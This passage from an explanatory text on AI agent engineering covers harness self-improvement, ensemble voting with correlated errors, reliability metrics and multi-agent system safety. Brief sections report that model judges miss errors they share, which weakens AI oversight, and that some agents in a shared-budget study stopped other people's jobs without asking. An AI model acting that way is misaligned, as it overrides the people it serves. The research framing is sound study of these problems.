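A ratchet always continues from the version with the highest score. Wang and colleagues tested whether that version has the most room for improvement. For each combination of benchmark and harness, they made three further variants of each of the four improved agents by the same process and measured the average gain. The highest-scoring agent did not gain the most in any of the four groups. Existing methods' selection rules picked the agent with the largest later gain in 9% and 18% of cases on the banking tasks, worse than the 25% expected from a random choice. On the terminal tasks, they picked it in 56% and 60% of cases.

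This doesn't show that developers should build on weaker agents. A low-scoring agent has more failures left to fix, and if its score was partly bad luck, its variants will appear to improve even when they are no better. An agent that improves from 28% to 33% gains more than one that improves from 36% to 38%, but most developers would rather have the second.

The results for strict rules for keeping versions are similarly ambiguous. In the replays of past searches, a strict rule retained the best version in six pools instead of 15. Wang and colleagues also scored each rule partly on how few versions it kept. A rule scored 1 if it kept only the best version, 1/4 if it kept the best and three others, and 0 if it lost the best. With MiniSWE, the strict rule lowered the average score from 0.31 to 0.25 on the banking tasks and from 0.25 to 0.125 on the terminal tasks. With Codex, it raised the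 score from 0.19 to 0.25 and from 0.44 to 0.50. Each average covers four pools, so a single pool can move it by as much as 0.25.

Of the four methods, A-Evolve comes closest to a ratchet. It always modifies the highest-scoring version and keeps a variant only if it scores higher. Two of its four best agents came from the first of 20 rounds, one from the second and one from the fourth. In the final tests, three of the four had a lower average success rate than the original. AHE and HyperAgents keep every variant that runs properly, even if its score is lower. Seven of their eight best agents came from the ninth round or later, and all eight improved on the original.

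It is tempting to blame the ratchet for A-Evolve's poor results, but the methods also differ in how they diagnose failures and propose changes. Wang and colleagues then built an improved version of A-Evolve, called Audit-Guided Evolution (AGE), which suggests that those differences matter more. AGE makes four revisions:

- If several versions tie for the highest score, it builds on the one that does worse than the original on the fewest tasks.
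- It diagnoses failures from a record of what the agent did, and separates observations from guesses about their causes.
- It makes one coherent change at a time, after checking which other parts of the harness produce or use the affected data.
- It keeps a variant with a higher score, as before, and now also one with an equal score and a lower cost.

AGE is therefore still a ratchet, but it had the highest average success rate in all four settings, 3.5 to 7.9 points above the original agents. It lost fewer tasks than A-Evolve in three settings and the same number in the fourth.

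Its lead over the next-best method was only 0.9 to 1.6 points, and Wang and colleagues ran it once in each setting. They had also designed it after studying earlier searches on the same two benchmarks, so a fair test would need new benchmarks. AGE scored each new version on one attempt at each of 19 or 20 tasks. For an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, such a score has a standard error of about 10 points, so many of the ratchet's decisions must have been due to luck.

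*Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with combinations more directly. For each new task, a language model proposes two versions of the harness, one with general improvements and one with improvements for that field of work. The system tries both on the task and compares the agent's behaviour with its behaviour under the original harness. The language model can then merge the edits, revise the ones that conflict, adopt one version or keep the original. This raised scores on three benchmarks of professional work, by up to 11.5 points. But the system has no correct answers to check against when it makes these decisions, so Xu and colleagues treat the comparisons as evidence of how an edit changed the agent's behaviour, not as proof that it helped.

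None of these methods prevents all losses. Across its four settings, AGE gained 36 tasks and lost 10, while A-Evolve gained 19 and lost 19.

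## Ensembles and the independence of errors

Since no way of improving an agent prevents every loss, a developer may prefer to run several models on the same task, so that the others can outvote one that fails. A group of models that combine their answers is called an ensemble. For example, three calculation specialists might answer every request, and the system would return any answer that at least two of them give. Like a parallel system in reliability theory, such a group can do better than any of its members.

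If each member is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability *p*³, and exactly two are right with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The vote is therefore right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Three members that are each right 80% of the time give a vote that is right 89.6% of the time. At 50% the vote gains nothing, and below 50% it is worse than a single member. If the members have different accuracies *a*, *b* and *c*, the vote is right with probability

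*ab* + *ac* + *bc* − 2*abc*.

### A better member and a worse vote

Suppose the three specialists are right 80%, 85% and 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 91.2% of the time. A developer then raises the first specialist's accuracy to 85%. If its errors are still independent of the others', the vote's accuracy rises to 92.7%.

But suppose she reached 85% by training the first specialist to copy the second. The two would then always agree, so the third specialist would never affect the majority vote. The vote would be right only 85% of the time, 6.2 points less than before the change. The first specialist would still gain five points on its own benchmark, so a ratchet would keep the copy.

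Even much weaker imitation can do harm. If the third specialist's errors remain independent, the vote's accuracy falls below its original 91.2% once the correlation between the first two specialists' errors exceeds about 0.19. Developers could easily cause such a correlation by accident, for example by distilling two specialists from the same teacher.

Ensembles often work well because their members' errors are uncorrelated. Sculley and colleagues warned in 2015 that improving one member can therefore make the whole less accurate if its remaining errors are more like the others'. The two checkers that came to approve the same wrong figure, an example of upstream compatibility error, failed in this way.

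Adding a weak member to an ensemble can therefore improve its accuracy more than adding a strong one. Suppose two specialists are right 85% and 80% of the time, with independent errors. With a second copy of the better one, the majority vote is right 85% of the time. With a third independent specialist that is right only 70% of the time, it is right 88.3% of the time.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

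Engineers relied on independent errors long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently and rarely, they should almost never fail together.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and did not discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

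Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. A version failed a case if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight versions failed. If the versions had failed independently at their observed rates, there would have been about 126 joint failures. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence.

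The effect could be large. In one pair of versions, the Virginia version failed 2,297 of a million cases and the California version failed 936. They failed together on 325 cases, whereas independent failures would have coincided on about two.

Some of the shared faults were geometric errors. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared faults came from the specification, which they had rewritten after difficulties in an earlier experiment.

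Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Their result came from one fairly small program. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

### Why separate work produces joint failures

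Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain that programs written independently can still fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others.

Let *θ*(*x*) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. The average of *θ* over all inputs is *p*, the failure rate of a randomly chosen version. If two programmers work separately, both their programs fail on a particular input with probability *θ*². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

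E[*θ*²] = *p*² + Var(*θ*).

If failures were independent, both versions would fail with probability only *p*². The variance of the difficulty is positive unless every input is equally hard. So when difficulty varies, separately developed versions fail together at a higher rate than the product of their failure rates, on average over the versions that programmers might write. When one version fails, the input is probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

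For example, suppose 80% of inputs are easy and 20% are hard. A version fails on 5% of easy inputs and 30% of hard ones, so its overall failure rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 10%. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1% of inputs. The actual figure is

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.30² = 2%.

The extra percentage point is the variance of *θ*. A vote among three versions would fail on 2.8% of inputs if their errors were independent, but it fails on 4.9%, which is still about half the failure rate of a single version.

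Eckhardt and Lee show that assuming independence can be very misleading for systems that must hardly ever fail. They imagined versions that each fail on two inputs in 10,000, with a few inputs on which up to 10% of versions fail. If the versions failed independently, five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in their model it takes seventeen.

Adding versions can make a majority vote less reliable. Suppose all versions are correct on the same 90% of inputs, but 60% of them fail on each remaining input. A single version then fails on 6% of inputs on average, and a vote of three fails on about 6.5%. As more versions vote, the failure rate approaches 10%, because most versions are wrong on each of the hard inputs. If no input makes more than half of the versions fail, however, a vote is on average at least as reliable as a single version.

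Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to versions developed by deliberately different methods. If methods A and B find different inputs hard, the probability that one version of each fails on the same input is

E[*θ*_A*θ*_B] = *p*_A*p*_B + Cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose both methods produce versions with the same failure rates as before, but the 20% of inputs that are hard for each method are easy for the other. The two versions then fail together on only 0.75% of inputs, which is less than if their failures were independent.

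Even without such luck, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of a pair of A versions and a pair of B versions, because *θ*_A*θ*_B cannot exceed (*θ*_A² + *θ*_B²) / 2 on any input. A mixed pair may still fail together more often than two versions from the better method.

Testing can undo this advantage. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the trade-off between making each version more reliable and keeping the versions different. If developers improve every member of an ensemble against the same benchmark, they may remove the errors that only some members make and leave those that the benchmark cannot detect in any member.

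### Do better language models make more similar mistakes?

Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so we have little reason to expect their errors to be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both models answered wrongly. Among 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, agreement was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

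Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew them, architecture and size.

This measure covers only one of the two things that damage a vote. It shows how often models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but not how often they are wrong on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that reflects both. If *c*_obs is how often two models agree and *c*_exp is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, their similarity is

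*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions. Independent models would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3 ≈ 81.3% of the questions. If the two agree on 91%, *κ* is about 0.52. It would be 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects each model's uncertainty.

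Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other, and this trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the greater similarity in errors among more accurate models. When the key is wrong, accurate models agree on the right answer and the benchmark counts this as a shared error. Suppose 2% of four-option questions have a wrong key, and two models otherwise err independently and at random. They will appear to agree on 46% of their shared errors if both are really 80% accurate, and on 87% if both are 95% accurate, even though their real mistakes are no more alike.

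A large programming study found the opposite trend. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs in five languages for 224 contest problems. For each pair of programs, they counted the tests that both failed, subtracted the number expected by chance and divided by the standard deviation. With ten tests, two programs that fail exactly the same ones score 3, and independent programs score 0 on average.

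The average on ordinary inputs was 2.04, so failures were far from independent. But the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. Programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.80, while those from two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, scored 2.40. Programs from the same model tended to fail together even when the model was strong, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

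The studies measured different kinds of shared error, such as choosing the same wrong option on a multiple-choice test and writing programs that fail the same tests. Strong models may avoid the simple programming errors that weak ones share, so the evidence that errors grow more alike is fairly good for multiple-choice questions but does not extend to every task. All three studies found that errors overlap much more than they would if they were independent.

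### Many voters, few independent votes

A large committee cannot vote away errors that its members share. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, treat each voter's judgment of a case as the sum of a part common to all voters and a part of its own. Let *ρ* be the proportion of the variation that is common. As voters join, their individual parts average out, but the common part remains. If each voter is right with probability *p* > 0.5, the error rate of a majority approaches

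Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) also proves that correlated errors put such a floor under the error rate.

Li and Hai estimated *ρ* from 174,384 votes by 28 language models approving or rejecting factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to misleading questions. *ρ* averaged about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. At that value, an unlimited number of voters that are each right 80% of the time reach only about 86% accuracy, while three equally accurate but independent voters would reach 89.6%.

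Asking one model several times helped even less. The median correlation between repeated answers was 1.00, and a vote among three of them barely reduced the loss. (The estimates leave out models that approved or rejected nearly everything.)

*Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, uses a formula for how many independent votes a group is worth. If *n* equally accurate models have errors with pairwise correlation *r*, their votes are worth

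*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 votes, and no number of them is worth more than two. A large family can also dominate the result. If five of nine voters are near-copies, they win every vote, including those on which they are all wrong. One remedy is to let each family vote among itself first and then count one vote per family. According to *Hidden Clones*, this has no advantage when the families are all the same size, because an ordinary vote then already gives them equal weight.

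Votes among real models have given mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models answered multiple-choice questions about law. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper concludes that the models collectively know the answers. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because if every question had four options, fifteen models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The paper also goes too far in claiming that reliability must come from better models or better sources, and not from consensus. The vote included all fifteen models, and a smaller group chosen for accuracy and diversity might do better.

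Combining strong models gains little if they share most of their errors. *SLMJury* (2026) took the five best judges of answers from a set of small models and tested all ten possible panels of three. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Even this gain could be luck, since the panel was the best of ten. When the models debated, they did worse than the strongest debater alone.

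### When one model checks another

Developers often ask a second model to check the first one's answers. This is similar to a vote, because the checker catches an error only if it does not make the same error.

Suppose a writing specialist gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and a checker approves any answer that matches its own. If the checker is also wrong on 15 of those 20, and the two give the same wrong answer on a third of those 15, the checker approves five wrong answers. If they give the same wrong answer on 60%, the average Kim and colleagues found on HELM, it approves nine.

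Kim and colleagues tested this kind of checker by using one model's answers as the key for grading others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared errors as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A ratchet that uses such a judge may therefore reject a specialist for improving beyond the judge's ability.

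Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges read free-form answers without seeing the correct ones. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and Llama got 51%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. They note that this doesn't show that similarity causes the bias, since nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar without also making it less capable.

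Choosing a judge from another company thus removes only part of the problem. Adding more judges and requiring them all to agree also protects less than it seems to. Suppose five judges each approve 25% of bad answers. All five will approve the same bad answer only about 0.1% of the time if they err independently, but 25% of the time if they always err together.

Li and Hai suggest measuring the correlations and then choosing how many approvals to require. They did this on half of their cases and tested the result on the other half, weighting some mistakes more heavily than others. A simple majority gave an average loss of 60.3. Choosing the threshold to suit these weights, but assuming independence, lowered the loss to 52.5. Taking the measured correlations into account as well lowered it to 50.8, so most of the gain came from considering the weights.

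### Mixed groups still help

The strongest recent evidence for voting comes from a repeat of the 1986 experiment. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the old missile specification to coding agents built from five harnesses and 23 models. Each agent wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of entry test that the students' programs had faced.

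| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version, per million cases | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Cases on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |

The agents' failures were not independent either. In 121 of the 210 pairs among the 21 imperfect versions, both versions failed on exactly the same cases. Most of these pairs involved different harnesses. Many versions had the same error in a condition that tests whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle contains them when they form a long, flat triangle.

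Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a vote of three. The share with no failures rose from 56% for single versions to 68% for groups.

One bad version caused over half of all the single-version failures, which makes the improvement in the average look larger. But the other 47 versions still averaged 173 failures, more than the groups' 131. Voting removed many of the faults that only one member had, but it could not remove the shared ones. The worst groups failed on 419 cases.

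This experiment used one specification and did not compare mixed groups with groups from a single agent. Nogueira and colleagues made that comparison by dividing the gain from voting by the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of five programs from at least two models achieved 44% of the possible gain, while groups from a single model achieved 24%. Overall, voting with five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, whereas independent failures would have raised it to about 0.95.

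The single-model groups nevertheless had the higher reliability, 0.94 against 0.91. This is probably because strong models wrote more of the programs that passed the initial tests, so more of the single-model groups consisted of their programs. These figures need some caution because it is unclear how single programs could have an average reliability of 0.88. Nogueira and colleagues define reliability as passing every test, and only about two thirds of the retained programs did.

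Mixing models in an ensemble reduces shared failures, but it does not make up for choosing weak models. As with any other module, a developer replacing one of the models needs to test the new version in the ensemble.

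## From higher average scores to dependable behaviour

Even if a developer tests every new module within the whole system and the system's average score rises, people may still be unable to depend on it, because an average doesn't show whether the system fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones each day.

### Succeeding once, on average and every time

An agent that attempts the same tasks repeatedly has several success rates. Average success, often written pass@1, is the share of all attempts that succeed. The share of tasks that the agent completes in at least one of *k* attempts is pass@*k*, and the share it completes in all *k* attempts is pass^*k*. If the agent completes a task with probability *p*, independently on each attempt, that task contributes

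- *p* to average success
- 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* to success in at least one attempt
- *p*^*k* to success in all attempts.

Two agents can have the same average score and still behave differently. Suppose each succeeds on 60% of its attempts at a set of 100 tasks. The steady agent always completes the same 60 tasks and never completes the other 40. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of success each time it attempts any of the tasks.

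| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 60% | 99% |
| Five successes in five attempts | 60% | 8% |

A ratchet on average success doesn't distinguish between the two agents, although they suit different uses. The erratic agent is better for someone who can easily check the results, because she can run it again until it succeeds. If the agent issues refunds unsupervised, the steady one is better, since its owner can learn which 40 tasks not to give it.

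Evaluators estimate these rates by considering every way to choose *k* attempts from the *N* made at a task. If an agent succeeds in seven of ten attempts, there are 120 ways to choose three of them. All three attempts succeeded in 35 of these, and all three failed in one. The estimates are therefore 29% for three successes in three attempts and 99% for at least one. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that the higher figure describes repeated attempts by the current agent, and neither predicts nor limits what the agent could do after more training.

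Real agents fall between the steady agent and the erratic one. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. An attempt counted as a success only if it left the company's records with every required change and no others.

| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 attempts |
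|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have average scores less than a point apart, but Astra succeeded on every attempt at more than twice as many tasks as Kimi-K3. Qwen completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but its result varied between attempts on 78% of them. Some of this variation may have come from the simulated customers, whose replies could also differ from one attempt to the next.

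The agents were still far steadier than their averages suggest. If Kimi-K3 had a 57.4% chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about one task in 67,000. It actually did so on 17.6% of tasks, so most of those must be tasks it almost never fails.

### Where the inconsistency comes from

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, 2026) found a similar gap on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. An agent using GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. They then tested several possible causes, measuring how often agents succeeded in three out of three attempts.

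An obvious possible cause of inconsistency is the random choice of words when a language model writes. Removing this randomness raised the rate of three successes from 12.5% to 18.0% for one small model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. Without randomness, an agent can evidently repeat a bad plan as consistently as a good one. Cosmetic changes to the screen also affected some models, lowering Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 61.2% to 55.7%.

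Unclear instructions had a larger effect. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the grading program would check, the GPT-5 agent's rate rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Allowing up to five retries, with specific feedback after each failure, raised its rate to 63.2% and Kimi 2.5's from 35.7% to 63.4%. The feedback came from a simulated user with access to the grading results, so ordinary users could rarely give feedback as good. But the experiment suggests that part of an agent's unreliability comes from the request, and raising a module's benchmark score would not remove that part.

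### Two years of progress

If higher averages brought dependability with them, the most capable models should also be much the most reliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on GAIA, a set of research tasks for a general assistant, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill, they divided reliability into four parts:

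- consistency over repeated attempts
- robustness to rephrased requests, faulty tools and changed data formats
- predictability, or whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often and how badly it breaks the rules of its task.

The models became much more accurate over the two years, but their overall reliability score, which excludes safety, improved only a little. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Some parts of reliability improved more than others. Recent models' confidence matched their average success more closely, and they broke fewer rules on τ-bench. They handled faulty tools well, but many still failed when a request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

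This is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can change separately, but the size of the gap depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. If an agent completes a task with probability *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails. An agent whose success rate rises from 10% to 90% on every task keeps the same consistency, 0.64, although its chance of succeeding five times in a row rises from almost zero to 59%. An agent that improves from 10% to 50% becomes less consistent by this measure. The researchers deliberately separated reliability from capability, but someone who needs a refund issued correctly every time cares about both.

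The tests were also narrow. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark. They used only 26 tasks from τ-bench because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. They kept safety out of the overall score so that good average behaviour could not hide a rare disaster.

### Long chains of steps

Small differences in reliability become large when a task has many steps. If every step must succeed and the steps fail independently, a task of 100 steps succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰⁰:

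- at 99% per step, 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%
- at 99.9% per step, 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

On a benchmark of single steps, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% is less than one point and could easily be mistaken for noise.

The effect appears in much shorter chains when the steps are harder. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) presents 105 tasks in which an agent works on real software through typed commands. Each task has several segments, and later segments depend on what the agent changed in earlier ones. A pass rate of 88% per segment compounds to about 46% over six segments, and a rate of 74% compounds to about 16%. None of the six models tested completed even half of the tasks.

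The calculation assumes that one failed step ruins the task, but an agent may notice a mistake and correct it. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, the agent notices 90% of its failures, and a second attempt at the step also succeeds 99% of the time. The chance of getting past each step is then

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.9989,

and the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time. Noticing nine mistakes out of ten helps almost as much as making a tenth as many. This works only if the agent can undo the mistake, which it can do with a mistyped command but perhaps not with a payment. An unnoticed error can also make later steps harder, and then the simple formula is too optimistic.

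Reliability also depends on whether failures share a cause. Suppose 90% of requests are clear and the agent never fails on them, while the other 10% are ambiguous and every step has a 10% chance of failing. The average failure rate is 1% per step, but the agent completes 90% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if every step failed independently at that rate, because its failures are concentrated in a few requests. Correlated errors, which make voting less reliable, therefore make a chain of steps more likely to succeed. People with ambiguous requests don't benefit, and trying again will hardly help them.

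### How errors spread between agents

When several agents share a task, one agent can correct another's mistake or build on it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals. In a centralised team, a coordinator divides the work and checks the results. A hybrid team adds some direct discussion between the workers to the centralised design.

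| Structure | Average success | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Error amplification in the work records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The amplification figures estimate how much extra work the agents did because of failures in coordination, so 17.2 does not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often. Dividing the average failure rates in the table gives 1.18 for independent teams and about 1 for the rest, while the paper puts the ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency, amplification on its own did not significantly predict success.

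The order of the structures still makes sense. Nobody checks the agents' work in an independent team, so their mistakes pass straight into the answer. In a centralised team, a coordinator catches some mistakes. Centralised teams left out necessary information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. But coordination also creates mistakes, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, which affected 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

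The task mattered far more than the team's structure. On financial analysis, where agents could research filings, news and operations in parallel, a coordinator raised average success from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each action depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, with success falling from 56.8% to 34.6% for the best kind and 17.0% for the worst.

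### Safety as a property of the system

All these measures count completed tasks. Nancy Leveson, who with John Knight ran the experiment on 27 versions of a missile program, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety differs from reliability. A component is reliable if it does what its specification says, but whether that is safe depends on what surrounds it. Nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining one of its valves. In her view, accidents often come from interactions between components that all work as specified, so engineers should state what the whole system must never do and design controls to prevent it.

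One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared during its descent in December 1999. The lander sent no data on the way down, so investigators had to infer the cause. They concluded that it was most likely a false signal from the landing legs. In their reconstruction, the legs unfolded high above the surface, and the jolt briefly triggered the touchdown sensors, as was normal. The software's engineers had understood such signals to mean that the spacecraft had landed, so the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. According to Leveson, the legs, the sensors and the software all met their specifications.

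*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that AI agents can combine in the same way. It calls an agent safe in isolation if it never requests a program from a forbidden list when it runs alone. The proof constructs two series of agents that are safe in isolation but can send each other numbers. A pair with one agent from each series is unsafe exactly when both have the same position in their series. With 100 agents in each series, only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs are unsafe, and testing the agents individually would reveal none of them. The agents are artificial, so the proof doesn't show how often this happens.

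*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes groups of agents that each hold harmless facts about a person. Someone who questions them all can combine their answers to infer the person's identity or health condition, even though each answer would pass a privacy check. Bias can also arise in a group. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), language models that showed no preference when tested alone developed a shared one after repeated interaction.

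*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured the joint results of agents that serve different people, testing five leading models in 77 scenarios. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had jobs to run overnight, and all the jobs drew on one budget that was too small to cover them. The best plan was to run the most valuable jobs and drop the rest. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving all the researchers achieved 64% of the greatest possible value. When each researcher had a separate agent, the agents together achieved 30% if they could exchange messages and 7% if they could not.

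Some models made things worse for individuals by stopping other people's jobs without asking. Opus 5's agents never did this but together still wasted most of the budget's value, which makes their result the clearer example. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for setting priorities. Adding a team lead, told to rank jobs by value, raised the results of teams of four and eight above the single agent's.

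Teams of agents sometimes did better than a single agent. In a simulated clinic that had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, new instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent that handled every caller. One instruction was never to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day appointment. Giving every agent a rule about the clinic's outcome therefore helped more than having one agent handle every caller.

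### Contracts between modules

Assume-guarantee reasoning, an approach from software engineering, offers stronger assurance than average scores. Each module gets a contract that states an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. The guarantee must hold whenever the inputs satisfy the assumption. If every module's guarantee is enough to satisfy the next module's assumption, the modules fit together.

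In the Norway system, the search specialist's contract might require it to return a population and an area for the same year, each with its unit. Given these, the calculation specialist must return the correct density with its unit. Given that density, the writing specialist must return a sentence that states it correctly. If all three meet their contracts, the reply is right, and a developer can replace any of them with another that meets the same contract.

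Learned modules sometimes break their contracts, but the argument survives if they do so rarely. Suppose a system with acceptable input gives an unacceptable result. Some module must have been the first to break its contract. Every module before it kept its promise, so its own input was acceptable. The system therefore fails only if at least one module breaks its contract on acceptable input. If module *i* does this on a share *v*ᵢ of requests, then

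probability of system failure ≤ *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ.

By the union bound, if ten modules each break their contracts on at most 0.1% of requests, the system fails on at most 1% and so complies at least 99% of the time. The bound doesn't require independence, because it allows for the worst case, in which no two modules fail on the same request. If the modules always failed together, the system would comply 99.9% of the time, and if they failed independently, 99.004%.

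The bound is useful only when violations are rare. If each of 100 steps fails 1% of the time, the bound on the system's failure rate is 100%. Showing that violations are rare takes many tests. To show with 95% confidence that one module's violation rate is at most 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 randomly chosen test requests with no violations. Showing this for ten modules at once, with the same overall confidence, takes about 5,300 such requests for each module.

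Writing the contracts is harder still, because learned modules such as the photograph captioner have no full specification. Kästner and colleagues point out that developers can at best say how often such a model is right on a sample, and that these accuracies don't combine in a simple way across modules. A contract can still cover simpler properties that ordinary code can check, such as whether a caption is short or whether a search result contains a number, a unit and a year. Code can't easily check whether the number is true, so the Norway system could meet every checkable requirement and still report the wrong density.

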